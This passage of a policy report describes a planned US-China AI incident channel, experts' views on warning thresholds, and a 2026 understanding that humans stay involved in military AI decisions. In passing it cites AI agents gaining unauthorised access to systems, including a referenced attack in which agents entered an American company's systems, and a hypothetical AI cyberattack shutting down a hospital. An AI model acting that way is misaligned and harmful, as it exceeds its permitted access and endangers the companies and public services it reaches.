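The American announcement did not say which agencies would run the channel or which incidents it would cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

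Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks and said both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

Whether Washington would have had to warn Beijing about the Hugging Face attack depends on the threshold. Triolo's might have required a warning, since the agents entered an American company's systems, but Chan's would not have, because no hospital or power station failed. A low threshold would give both governments practice at using the channel, but would require them to tell a rival about weaknesses in their own companies' security. A high one would keep those weaknesses secret, but officials might then use the channel for the first time during a crisis.

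Policy researchers had already proposed parts of this arrangement. Bucknall and colleagues had identified a shared definition of an AI incident, and agreement on whom to tell, as safe subjects for cooperation. The scientists who met in London in April 2026 had asked the leading AI countries to share information about threats. The channel fits both proposals, but neither government has published a draft or memo that mentions either, and hotlines between rival powers are an old idea. Triolo and the Brookings researchers commented after the announcement, so their comments are not evidence that any of them helped to draft it.

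### November in Shenzhen

Bessent gave more details in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit that also organises Track II dialogues. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange is more ambitious than a hotline because it could change how developers test their models even when nothing has gone wrong. He may have spoken of practices rather than joint tests because of the risk of helping a rival.

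On 17 November the talks were still due, and nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The day before, Washington had tightened its chip controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States. China threatened countermeasures.

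Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said the two sides would advance the AI dialogue there, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. It is unclear from public accounts whether officials also held the promised exchange as a separate session.

The next day, Bessent gave the most specific result, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent also ruled out autonomous AI for "major military actions".

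This covers far more decisions than the nuclear agreement of 2024, but it is looser, because an officer who approves a list of targets in ten seconds counts as "involved" and each army can decide which actions are "major". The Chinese account was more general. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a wider agreement on "minimum guardrails", but neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account confirms it.

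The human-control language resembles both the Track II statements and what Chinese officials had been saying at the UN since 2023. No public document traces it to a policy lab. The two governments had not published a joint text on military AI, so each could still interpret the understanding in its own way. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two presidents were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
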